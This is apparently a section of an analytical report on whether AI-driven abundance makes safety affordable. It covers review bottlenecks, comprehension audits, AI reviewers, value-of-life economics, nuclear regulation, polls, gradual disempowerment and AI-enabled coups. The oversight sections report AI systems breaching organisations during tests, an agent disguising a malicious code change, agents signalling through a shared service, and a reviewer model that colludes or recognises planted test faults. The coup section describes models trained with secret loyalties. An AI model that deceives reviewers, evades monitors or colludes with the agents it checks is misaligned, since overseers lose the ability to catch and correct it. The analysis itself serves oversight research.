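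Like OpenAI, Anthropic lost control of tests. It disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Misconfiguration is an engineering failure, so this case also supports the sceptic. But it suggests that such failures are common enough, even at companies that take safety seriously, for governments and customers to plan for them.

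### More output for the same reviewers

Such incidents can be caught early only if someone examines what agents do, and agents are producing more and more work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) starts from the claim that AI already writes at least 75 per cent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic predicts that if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

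In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found pull requests running at 2.09 times their baseline. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reviews before it is added. If total review time stayed the same, each request would get a little under half as much attention as before.

Bodkin and colleagues looked at leading open-source AI projects and found that output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments still. Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, because a reviewer can read closely without commenting, and AI may use more lines to do the same job. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote AI company employees whose statements suggest that people are paying less attention. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam says that he barely looks at raw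 code anymore, and an Anthropic employee says they sometimes realise that "I have no idea what I've been up to".

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, argues that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification depends on human time and experience. A company may then profit from releasing unchecked work, since other people bear part of the harm when it fails.

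Suppose a piece of software costs $100 to write and $20 to check, so checking is a sixth of the total cost. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $1 and checking still costs $20, checking becomes 95 per cent of the total. The company can afford the $20 as easily as before, but a rival that skips the check can now charge $1 instead of $21. Previously, skipping it would only have cut the price from $120 to $100. Abundance therefore increases the competitive pressure to skip safety checks, because their cost stays the same in dollars but becomes a much larger share of the total.

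### Whether reviewers keep their judgement

A rich society could hire more reviewers, but they would help only if they could still judge what they see. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they must take over.

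Today's agents often ask their users to approve each step. People who approve many harmless requests stop reading them closely, a habit known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, trusting an agent to follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passed automated tests. Agents produce long records of plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so even a conscientious user may have to rely on such shortcuts.

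Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers train models partly on people's reactions, so if tired users approve poor work, models may learn to produce more of it.

Bodkin and colleagues wrote a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from early studies of people writing essays with AI. They also cite more direct evidence from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, and on average they saved no significant amount of time. These developers were acquiring a skill, and a reviewer with 20 years of practice may lose much less. But people who will be experienced reviewers in the 2040s still have to learn, and AI may be doing the work they would have practised on.

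Companies can slow this decline by spending money. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they rotate reviewers before their attention fails, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular work that maintains their skills. They also recommend that developers build pauses into agents at points where a person should think. A rich company can pay for all of this, which supports the affordability claim. But the pauses would make its agents slower, and it has less reason to accept that when its competitors don't.

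### Auditing what people understand

Comprehension audits are meant to make AI companies maintain the understanding that oversight requires. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors working inside a company choose pieces of its research and question the people responsible, much as in a thesis examination. The researchers must explain what they built, why they made the main decisions and how it can fail, without using AI to produce their answers. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if nobody in the industry can. At least one person must understand each important aspect of the work, and must have understood it when the work was approved.

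A failed audit would stop development of the audited work, and the release of any system that depends on it, until the team repaired the gap. Repeated failures would suspend a whole unit's permission to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases. These rules would keep development from outpacing human understanding. Anthropic's current measures don't track that understanding. Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" a piece of research when Claude does most of the work and a person supervises and approves the result, but a person can approve work without understanding it.

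The audits rely on sampling. If a fraction f of a company's projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits.

This formula does not include the total number of projects. If a company grows from 1,000 projects to 10,000 and a quarter of them still have no one who understands them, 17 audits will reveal the problem just as well as before. This is encouraging for oversight under abundance, because a fixed number of auditors can watch for widespread neglect however much a company produces.

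Sampling is much worse at finding a rare danger. If one project in 10,000 contains a serious act of sabotage by an AI system, 17 random audits have a 0.17 per cent chance of including it. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing projects that look risky, but then they have to know which signs indicate risk. Even a team that understands its project perfectly may be wrong about whether it is safe.

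Companies have practical reasons to resist these audits. The auditors need as much expertise as the people they question, and such experts are scarce. A failed audit could also delay a valuable product, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no AI company that has published a commitment to stop work on these grounds. But the audits would take little of most staff's time, since each meeting might last 90 minutes.

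### AI that does safety work

AI also makes some safety work far cheaper, which is the best evidence against the view that oversight must fall behind. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated researchers, AI agents that do safety research, had mitigated all ten of their target failures. If agents can correct known faults in other models cheaply, a company can afford many more corrections than its human researchers could make alone.

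However, a researcher who is given a target knows what to look for. Success on ten targets is weak evidence about faults that nobody has noticed, and people still have to confirm that a correction has removed the fault rather than just hidden it from the test. The result supports the affordability claim more for repairs than for oversight as a whole.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack also shows how much AI can help people discover what agents have done. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word). If the average record were 2 million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them all. METR and Redwood used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records and finished in six days on OpenAI's premises, using about $400,000 worth of computing.

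The AI reviewers also made mistakes that the investigators thought a competent person would have avoided. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. They often adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining. When an attacking agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless description, the reviewer did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

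GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they could not rule out lying and doubted they would have noticed.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents produce 100 changes to its software each week, and its staff have 100 hours to review them. A staff member needs one hour per change and always finds a serious fault if there is one. Two per cent of changes have such a fault, so the staff find both faulty changes each week.

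Output now grows tenfold, to 1,000 changes with 20 serious faults, while the staff still have 100 hours. Without AI reviewers, they can examine only a tenth of the changes. On average, they find two of the faults and miss 18.

An AI reviewer could read every change and pass suspicious ones to people. If it flags 19 of the 20 faults and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980 sound changes, people have 68 changes to examine. They find the 19 faults and have 32 hours left to check other changes at random.

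| Weekly output and reviewer | What people examine in 100 hours | Serious faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 changes, no AI reviewer | all 100 changes | 0 |
| 1,000 changes, no AI reviewer | 100 at random | 18 |
| 1,000 changes, reliable AI reviewer | 68 flagged, 32 at random | about 1 |
| 1,000 changes, AI reviewer that finds only half the faults | 59 flagged, 41 at random | about 10 |
| 1,000 changes, AI reviewer that flags 20% of sound changes | 100 of the 215 flagged | about 11 |

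A good AI reviewer thus lets the same staff cope with ten times the output. A reviewer that raises too many false alarms is about as bad as one that misses half the faults, because people run out of time before they reach the real faults. If output grew a hundredfold, the reliable reviewer would flag 190 real faults a week, too many for the staff to examine even without false alarms. The company would then need more human hours, agents that made fewer faults, or AI reviewers with authority to reject changes on their own.

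This arrangement counts as oversight only if people can still see what the agents do, judge it and stop it. They therefore need to know how often the AI reviewer misses a fault, which they can estimate by planting some. If the reviewer finds all 59 planted faults, they can be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of faults like those. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A reviewer that recognised the planted faults could catch every one and still let real ones through.

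The reviewer must also not share the weaknesses or aims of the agents it checks. Suppose it is a copy of the model that writes the code, and it deliberately passes all 20 faults while flagging the usual 49 sound changes. People would have 51 hours left for random checks, which would expose at least one fault in about two weeks out of three. If it instead behaved like the reliable reviewer but hid one especially dangerous fault each week, the 32 random checks would find that fault only about 3 per cent of the time. Human spot checks are therefore much more likely to expose a reviewer that passes every fault than one that hides only the most dangerous. A reviewer from a different developer might help, though models trained on similar data may miss similar faults.

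Finally, someone must act on what reviewers find. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using a shared service as a message board. Staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

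## What people pay and ask for as they grow richer

Companies will pay for more reviewers and slower agents only if customers, voters or courts make them. Economic models such as Jones's predict that people will want more safety as they grow richer. We can partly check this against wages, health budgets and pollution records, because people in many countries are already several times richer than their grandparents.

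### The price of a small risk

Economists measure the demand for safety by the value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death that together prevent one death on average. Suppose 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year. On average, the added risk will kill one of them, and together they receive $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is based on the price each worker puts on a small risk, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

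To estimate this value, economists compare the wages of similar workers who face different dangers. Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, matched the wages of American men in five censuses to the death rates in their industries. Their simpler equation is

w = bX + kf + e,

where w is a man's hourly wage, X stands for characteristics such as his education and home state, f is the number of deaths per million hours worked in his industry, and e is everything else. The number k is the extra hourly pay that goes with one more death per million hours. Over a million hours, workers therefore earn an extra k million dollars for one expected death. One estimate of k for 1980 was 5.66, which puts the value of a statistical life at $5.66 million. When Costa and Kahn also allowed for injuries that do not kill, k fell to about 4.2, because part of the extra pay had been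 compensation for those injuries.

Other errors can make the estimate too high or too low. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, so wages understate what an average person would want for taking the same risk. Highly productive workers can often get both better pay and a safer job, which hides some of the premium for risk. But the government's surveys included too many large firms and so understated the death rate, which makes the value of a life look too high. Costa and Kahn argue that most of these problems would make the growth in the value of a life look smaller than it was.

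### How the price rises with income

Costa and Kahn put the value of a statistical life at about $1 million in 1940 and $4 million to $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. Jobs became much safer over those years, mainly because death rates fell within industries rather than because workers moved to safer ones. If workers' demand for safety had stayed the same, the extra pay they required per unit of risk should have fallen as jobs became safer. It rose, so their demand for safety must have grown.

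The income elasticity of the value of life is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1 per cent. Costa and Kahn's estimates are 1.5 and 1.7, but most others are lower. In *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Masterman and Viscusi (2018) compared surveys that asked people in different countries what they would pay to reduce a risk, and found an elasticity of about 0.55 in affluent countries and 1.0 in poorer ones. Wage studies give similar estimates, about 0.5 in the United States and 1.1 elsewhere, although very few of them cover poor countries.

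If the elasticity is ε, a tenfold rise in income multiplies the value of a statistical life by 10^ε. Take someone who earns $60,000 a year and would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. The table shows what the same person would pay if they earned $600,000.

| Income elasticity | Payment to avoid the risk | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| (today, before the rise) | $1,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | $4,000 | 0.7% |
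| 1.0 | $10,000 | 1.7% |
| 1.6 | $40,000 | 6.6% |

At every elasticity in the table, the richer person pays more for the same protection. But at an elasticity of 0.6, safety takes a smaller share of the budget than before, which fits the first half of the affordability claim. This doesn't support the second half, because a person who will pay four times as much to avoid a danger is unlikely to want weaker protection from it.

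The high estimate rests on only five census years, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower of Costa and Kahn's two figures runs from 0.9 to 2.1. Their figures may also reflect more than rising income. They point out that a young worker has more to lose if old age is long and pleasant, and between 1900 and 1980 an American's chance of dying in the year after turning 65 fell from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. Comparing rich and poor people at a single time leaves out some of this change. If AI brings better medicine along with cheap goods, Costa and Kahn's higher figures may be the better guide, because people would again be growing richer and living longer at the same time. But American income per head rose only about two-and-a-half-fold between 1940 and 1980, so applying these elasticities to a tenfold rise means guessing that the pattern continues.

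### Health budgets

Americans have also spent a growing share of their resources on health. Hall and Jones report in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* that this share rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950 to 15.4 per cent in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 years to 76.9. They argue that sensible people do this as they get richer, because an extra year of life keeps its value while a third car adds little.

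In the simplest version of their model, the best share of resources to spend on health, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = h × v.

Here h is the percentage by which life lengthens when health spending rises by 1 per cent, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, as in Jones's models of AI risk. If h is 0.03 and v is 6, the best share to spend on health is about 15 per cent. If v reaches 12 as people grow richer and h stays the same, the best share is about 26 per cent. The share stops rising if medicine runs out of ways to extend life, because h then falls towards zero. Hall and Jones's projections of the share typically exceed 30 per cent by the middle of this century.

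Spending has since moved in that direction, though more slowly. The *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, puts health spending at 18.0 per cent of American GDP in 2024 and projects 20.3 per cent for 2033. TechTarget (2026) reports a newer official estimate of 18.4 per cent for 2025. If the share kept rising at the pace CMS projects, it would reach about 25 per cent in 2050. Hall and Jones's measure would give a somewhat higher figure, because it leaves investment out of the total.

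Health spending can take a rising share of income for reasons other than income growth. *Income and Health Spending* (Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2013) estimated the effect of income from a source of change unrelated to health, the swings in world oil prices between 1970 and 1990. These changed incomes most in the parts of the American South with large oil reserves. Hospital spending rose by 0.72 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra income, with an upper 95 per cent confidence limit of 1.13. At 0.72, a tenfold rise in income would raise health spending about fivefold, so its share of income would fall by nearly half. Even at 1.13, by the paper's calculation, income growth explains no more than half a percentage point of the 11-point rise in the health share between 1960 and 2005.

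The disagreement depends largely on where new treatments come from. A local oil boom can pay for more hospital beds, but it is unlikely to lead to the invention of heart surgery. If national wealth drives medical research, comparing oil regions will miss most of the effect of income on health spending. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this gap but give reasons to think it is small. Hall and Jones answer that technology is an incomplete explanation, since people chose to invest in those treatments and to use them. Acemoglu and colleagues have the better evidence because theirs separates income from other causes, but it covers one region, mainly one kind of spending, and changes in income far smaller than those AI enthusiasts expect.

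These results fit poorly with the models that recommend much stricter limits in a rich world. In Jones's equations, the income elasticity of the value of life equals γ + 1/v, where γ is his measure of diminishing returns. With v at 6, elasticities of 1.6, 1.0 and 0.6 imply a γ of about 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The case for ever stricter limits needs a γ above 1. Hall and Jones think that is likely on other grounds, but most of the wage and survey estimates suggest a lower figure. These estimates are a weak guide to how people value extinction risk, though, because the $1,000 a roofer wants for a slightly more dangerous job doesn't show what he would accept for a gamble with everybody's life.

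In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) collects further signs of what he calls a "pivot to safety" in rich countries. Health has taken a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States has risen sharply since 1970. He describes this evidence as correlational. Compliance costs could rise because voters want more protection or because agencies write clumsier rules.

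### Pollution and the rules that reduced it

Pollution is a closer comparison for AI safety than health care is, because clean air also benefits neighbours who pay nothing towards it, whereas the benefit of medicine goes to the person who buys it. *Economic Growth and the Environment* (Grossman and Krueger, 1994) studied city air and several kinds of river pollution in countries at different levels of income. By most measures, pollution rose as poor countries began to grow and later fell, usually starting to fall before income reached $8,000 a head. Economists call this upside-down U pattern the environmental Kuznets curve.

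The curve, in which pollution eventually falls as incomes grow, is fragile, so it gives the affordability claim little support. For several important air pollutants, it disappears when researchers change the form of the equation, account for other factors, or alter which countries, cities and years they include. The economist David Stern, one of its best-known critics, argues that emissions of most pollutants keep rising with income, though less than proportionally, and that new technology and policy can reduce them in poor countries as well as rich ones. Using 1990 data for the United States, Plassmann and Khanna (2006) found consistent evidence of the curve for coarse particles, but little for carbon monoxide or ground-level ozone.

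Where pollution did fall, it was usually because governments required it. The United States passed a strong Clean Air Act in 1970, then made refiners take the lead out of petrol, and in 1990 capped sulphur dioxide from power stations. Between 1970 and 2020, combined American emissions of six common air pollutants fell by more than three-quarters, while the economy more than tripled. Wealth probably helped through these laws, because richer voters asked for them and richer companies could afford the equipment to comply. A country that treated prosperity as a reason not to legislate would have removed the main cause of the improvement.

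Carbon dioxide fits the curve badly. World emissions from fossil fuels have more than doubled since 1970, and the average American still causes several times as much as the average Indian. Some rich countries have cut their emissions. Britain's have roughly halved since 1990, but partly because of climate policy and partly because factories moved abroad. Countries have less reason to cut carbon dioxide than local pollution because most of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose a country with 5 per cent of the world's people spends $1 billion on cuts that prevent $5 billion of damage, spread evenly across the world. Its own citizens gain only $250 million. If it spent the same $1 billion on preventing local smoke that did $5 billion of damage at home, they would gain the full $5 billion. Getting richer makes them value both cuts more, but it doesn't change the share of the benefit that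 goes abroad.

Some harms from AI, like those from smoke, fall mostly within one country. A faulty medical chatbot mostly injures its users, and their own legislature can act. An engineered pandemic or a misaligned system that nobody can stop would be more like carbon dioxide, because most of the victims would live outside the country that decided how much testing to require. As people grow richer, they might want more protection from such harms but not get it without an agreement between countries.

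Even if the curve were reliable, it would be little comfort, because it describes a period of growing damage followed by repair, and some damage cannot be repaired.

### Whether more production brings more danger

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that economic growth is part of the danger. They belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that wealthy countries should stop pursuing higher GDP and aim to meet everyone's needs within ecological limits. In their view, companies that compete for profit and speed will neglect safety, and the goods their machines make will use up more of the planet's resources.

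O'Neill and colleagues fear that "radical abundance" would encourage people to look for meaning in consumption, and that the extra resource use could end in ecological collapse. Their argument relies on the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually make more instead of using fewer resources. If AI halves the energy needed for each product and people buy three times as many, total energy use rises by half. O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on resource use, including data centres' energy use, along with not-for-profit ownership of the main AI laboratories and a preference for AI tools over agents that act on their own.

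O'Neill and colleagues want a cap on energy use because they expect goods to be plentiful. The cap would ration the planet's capacity to absorb damage, which people use up faster when goods are cheap. Like the fishing quota, it becomes more necessary as production gets cheaper, unless clean energy removes the damage.

Their argument is much weaker on misaligned systems. They write that building a human-level AI in an economy devoted to endless growth would mean training it to pursue growth. But developers train models to complete tasks and follow instructions, and O'Neill and colleagues offer no evidence that a country's economic targets influence a model's goals. They also recommend "satisficing", or meeting several needs well enough instead of maximising one thing. That would remove one motive for seizing resources, but a system could still have other motives for taking control, as in the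 museum example. Ending the profit motive would not end races either. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons for reasons other than profit.

If rich economies stopped growing, that would also raise the question of who would pay for safety. Post-growth economists can answer that an already rich society could give up some consumption to pay for protection, as people do in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

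### Electricity too cheap to meter

Nuclear power is the nearest historical case of a dangerous technology that was expected to bring abundance. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected an end to famine and much longer lives, which is close to what Musk and Amodei now expect from AI. Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors or nuclear fusion, but people came to associate the phrase with reactors.

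Electricity meters help ration power by letting utilities charge for each unit. If power had become almost free, utilities could have charged a flat fee and removed the meters. They would still have needed the concrete and steel that contain radiation from nuclear reactors.

A lower price for electricity does not remove the hazard, which comes from the physics of the fuel. Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments that keep giving off heat after the operators stop the chain reaction. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces nearly 200 just after it shuts down and about 15 a day later, which is enough to boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour. If the cooling fails, the fuel melts and can release its radioactive contents. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then cut off the power for cooling,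 and three of them melted down.

Cheap power would probably have increased the total danger, because the world would have built more reactors. Suppose each reactor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a severe accident in a year. With 400 reactors, there would be one such accident every 25 years on average, and with 4,000 there would be one every two and a half years. Each reactor would then have to be ten times safer to keep accidents as rare as before.

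Critics of nuclear regulation accept that nuclear power is hazardous but argue that the rules kept it from providing abundant energy. American operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, the engineer Jack Devanney argues that this standard lets regulators keep asking for more as long as the industry can afford it. In his account, the savings from a cheaper design make further precautions look reasonable, so nuclear power never becomes much cheaper than its rivals. Regulators also changed their requirements while plants were under construction, which forced builders to redo finished work.

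The critics can also point to deaths caused by delay. By a common estimate, coal causes about 25 deaths for every terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power causes about 0.03, including the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so if a rule delays it by five years and coal fills the gap, the delay causes about 1,000 deaths. The number would be lower where coal plants have modern filters, but few reactor rules could plausibly prevent that many deaths at a single plant. These figures give good support to Andreessen's complaint about delay.

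It is less clear how much of the lost abundance to blame on safety rules. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, interest rates rose, and many American utilities managed construction badly. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, in many cases before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to many more rules. South Korea, which had a safety regulator, brought its costs down by building the same designs repeatedly. The precautions also explain some of the low death rate. At Three Mile Island about half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material.

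The critics' case therefore supports better rules more than no rules. A regulator should weigh the danger of a new plant against that of the coal plant it would replace, settle the requirements before construction starts, and stop adding precautions when they save too few lives for the money. The same advice applies to AI in medicine, but less well to a system that might escape human control, because the regulator has no equivalent of the coal plant's yearly deaths to weigh against that risk.

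### What people tell pollsters

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology, asked 3,128 American adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025 whether they would give up speed in AI development for safety. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Nine per cent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules.

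The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center, which takes no position on AI policy, asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough, and 21 per cent said too far.

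The results agree despite the different sponsors and wording, so most Americans probably wanted more caution. All three surveys came before the attack on Hugging Face and the calls to slow down in 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

None of the questions specified what people would have to give up for safety. Someone who prefers safety to speed in general might change their mind on hearing that a cancer drug would arrive two years later, or might become more cautious on hearing how high many researchers put the risk of extinction. Gallup's wording also made it sound as if the rules already existed and the other option would remove them, which tends to increase support for the rules. And people can tell a pollster that they want regulation without letting it affect their vote, or while using the newest model every day. Economists often trust wages more than surveys because a worker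 who turns down a dangerous job gives up actual pay.

These polls also cannot show whether wealth makes people more cautious. Comparing rich and poor respondents would come closer, but people with high incomes also tend to be older and better educated, and are more likely to own shares in technology companies. The respondents were all still paying ordinary prices for rent and groceries, so their answers are at best guesses about what they would want if machines supplied nearly everything.

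## Who holds power when wealth no longer depends on citizens

Most Americans tell pollsters they want more caution with AI, but their wishes matter only if people in power have reason to listen. Those people have reason today because governments and companies need citizens to work, pay taxes, buy goods and serve in the army. If AI did nearly all the work, a country could be extremely rich while those who controlled its machines needed very little from anyone else. Abundance would then weaken one of the main checks on their power, and more of the restraint would have to come from formal oversight.

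### Why rulers need the people they rule

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the influence people exert deliberately, for example by voting or joining a boycott, from the influence they have because institutions can't run without them. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour. States that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

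Suppose a government takes 40 per cent of what its citizens earn, and each dollar it spends on schools eventually adds $3 to their earnings. The government gets back $1.20, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will build schools. If competition from AI halves the value of people's work, the same dollar adds only $1.50 to earnings and returns 60 cents, so the ruler loses money on every school. Strikes also become less powerful. A general strike today can stop most of an economy, but if people did only 5 per cent of the work, a strike would stop little more than that unless the rest depended on the remaining human jobs.

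The argument assumes that human work loses most of its value, which is uncertain. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model work as a collection of tasks, with machines taking over ever more complex ones. In their model, wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines eventually master everything people can do. Musk's forecast that jobs will become optional implies something close to a wage collapse, so anyone who relies on his version of abundance also has to account for its effect on power.

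### Losing influence while growing richer

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil in the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). In their account, powerful people and organisations look after ordinary people who bring them revenue or could threaten their position. Rulers of oil-rich states often neglect their citizens because their money comes from oil, and Drago and Laine expect owners of AI to have the same incentive. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine hope to avoid the curse partly by developing technology that keeps people economically useful.

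*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay later revised for the series, presents poverty as less of a concern. It calculates that after 16 doublings of their wealth, American billionaires could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000 by donating 1 per cent of it to foreigners. But contrary to predictions like Musk's, it argues that money would still matter, because abundance is finite and somebody must allocate it.

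Its main concern is a society that stops changing. Today it is hard to buy talent with money alone. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. If anyone with enough money could run copies of the best AI engineer, a newcomer with little capital could no longer win by being better at the work. Whoever was rich when AI replaced labour would stay ahead, even if a basic income kept everyone else comfortable.

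Drago and Laine mostly picture humans holding power, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose power altogether, without any AI system plotting to take it. Competing states would face the same pressure as companies to remove people from decisions. Officials might still sign the laws, but AI systems would draft them, interpret them and advise on whether to pass them. In the milder version, people stay wealthy but lose their say over what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

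The two accounts imply different remedies. Spreading ownership of AI companies would help against a greedy elite but would do little good if shareholders could no longer understand or direct what they owned. An AI system that reliably obeyed its owner would prevent a machine takeover but could make the elite stronger.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people slowly lose influence. This assumption is questionable, because mass unemployment might bring strikes, new parties and strict laws while workers still had the power to insist on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion in favour of replacing people. Both forces exist now, but nobody has measured which is stronger,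 so the paper is more persuasive as a description of a danger than as a forecast.

### Ownership after wages

If wages disappeared, income would go to whoever owned the machines, land and energy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel apply the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that rich people save more of their income, and that large funds earn higher returns because they can hire better managers and choose from more investments. If the rich start with half of all capital, and theirs grows by 7 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 5 per cent, they will own 87 per cent after a century. Today wages soften the effect, because most people don't live on what they own. Trammell and Patel think full automation will probably make inequality grow without end, and they see no obvious solution.

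Cheap AI labour could also ruin some of today's rich by shifting value to whatever limits production next, such as electricity or building permits. This would change who owns the valuable assets, but it wouldn't help people who own nothing.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, classify the main proposals for sharing the gains with everyone, and the choice between them affects power as well as income. People who live on a government payment could live very well, but like the creatures Hume imagined, who were too weak to resist humans, they would keep what they had only by permission. If the government cut the payment, they would have no labor to withhold and would have to rely on votes and courts. Shares in AI companies would be somewhat safer because the government would have to seize property instead of just cutting a payment, but only if a court could stop the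 seizure.

### Coups that need few people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster way for a few people to escape everyone else's control: a coup aided by AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. According to its summary, heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup, which could happen even in an established democracy.

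*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to a coup. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Developers could make any of these harder to detect by giving a model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users but would side with one person at the decisive moment.

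Suppose a plot needs 20 officers to obey an illegal order, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. All 20 will obey only about 12 per cent of the time. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them, the copies will probably all make the same choice, so if the model has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the plot goes ahead about 90 per cent of the time. But if the model's developers have trained it to refuse illegal orders reliably, the plot almost always fails. AI soldiers and clerks could therefore protect a constitution better than people do, provided somebody other than the likely plotters can check how they were trained.

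Abundance does nothing to prevent such a coup. A ruler with plentiful robots would need fewer followers and could more easily pay off those he still needed.

### What oil wealth did to democracy

Oil offers the best available test of how governments behave when their money doesn't come from their citizens. Political scientists call countries that live largely on such income rentier states. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, with 2,183 yearly observations. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated

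D = a + b × oil + c × minerals + d × ln(income) + other factors.

Ross measured oil and minerals by their exports as percentages of GDP, and income by GDP per head. He used values from five years earlier to make it less likely that he was measuring the effect of politics on oil. The other factors include the country's earlier democracy score, the Muslim share of its population and membership of the OECD.

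Each percentage point of GDP that came from oil exports lowered a country's score by about 0.035. At 45 per cent of GDP, roughly the level in Kuwait and Nigeria in the 1990s, oil exports lowered the score by about 1.5 points over five years. Exports of food and other farm goods did not lower it. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them or to private businesses.

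Ross suggested three explanations, all of which could apply to AI. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy support, so people make fewer demands. It also pays for police and soldiers to suppress dissent. And it makes a country richer without the education and specialised jobs that usually help people to organise.

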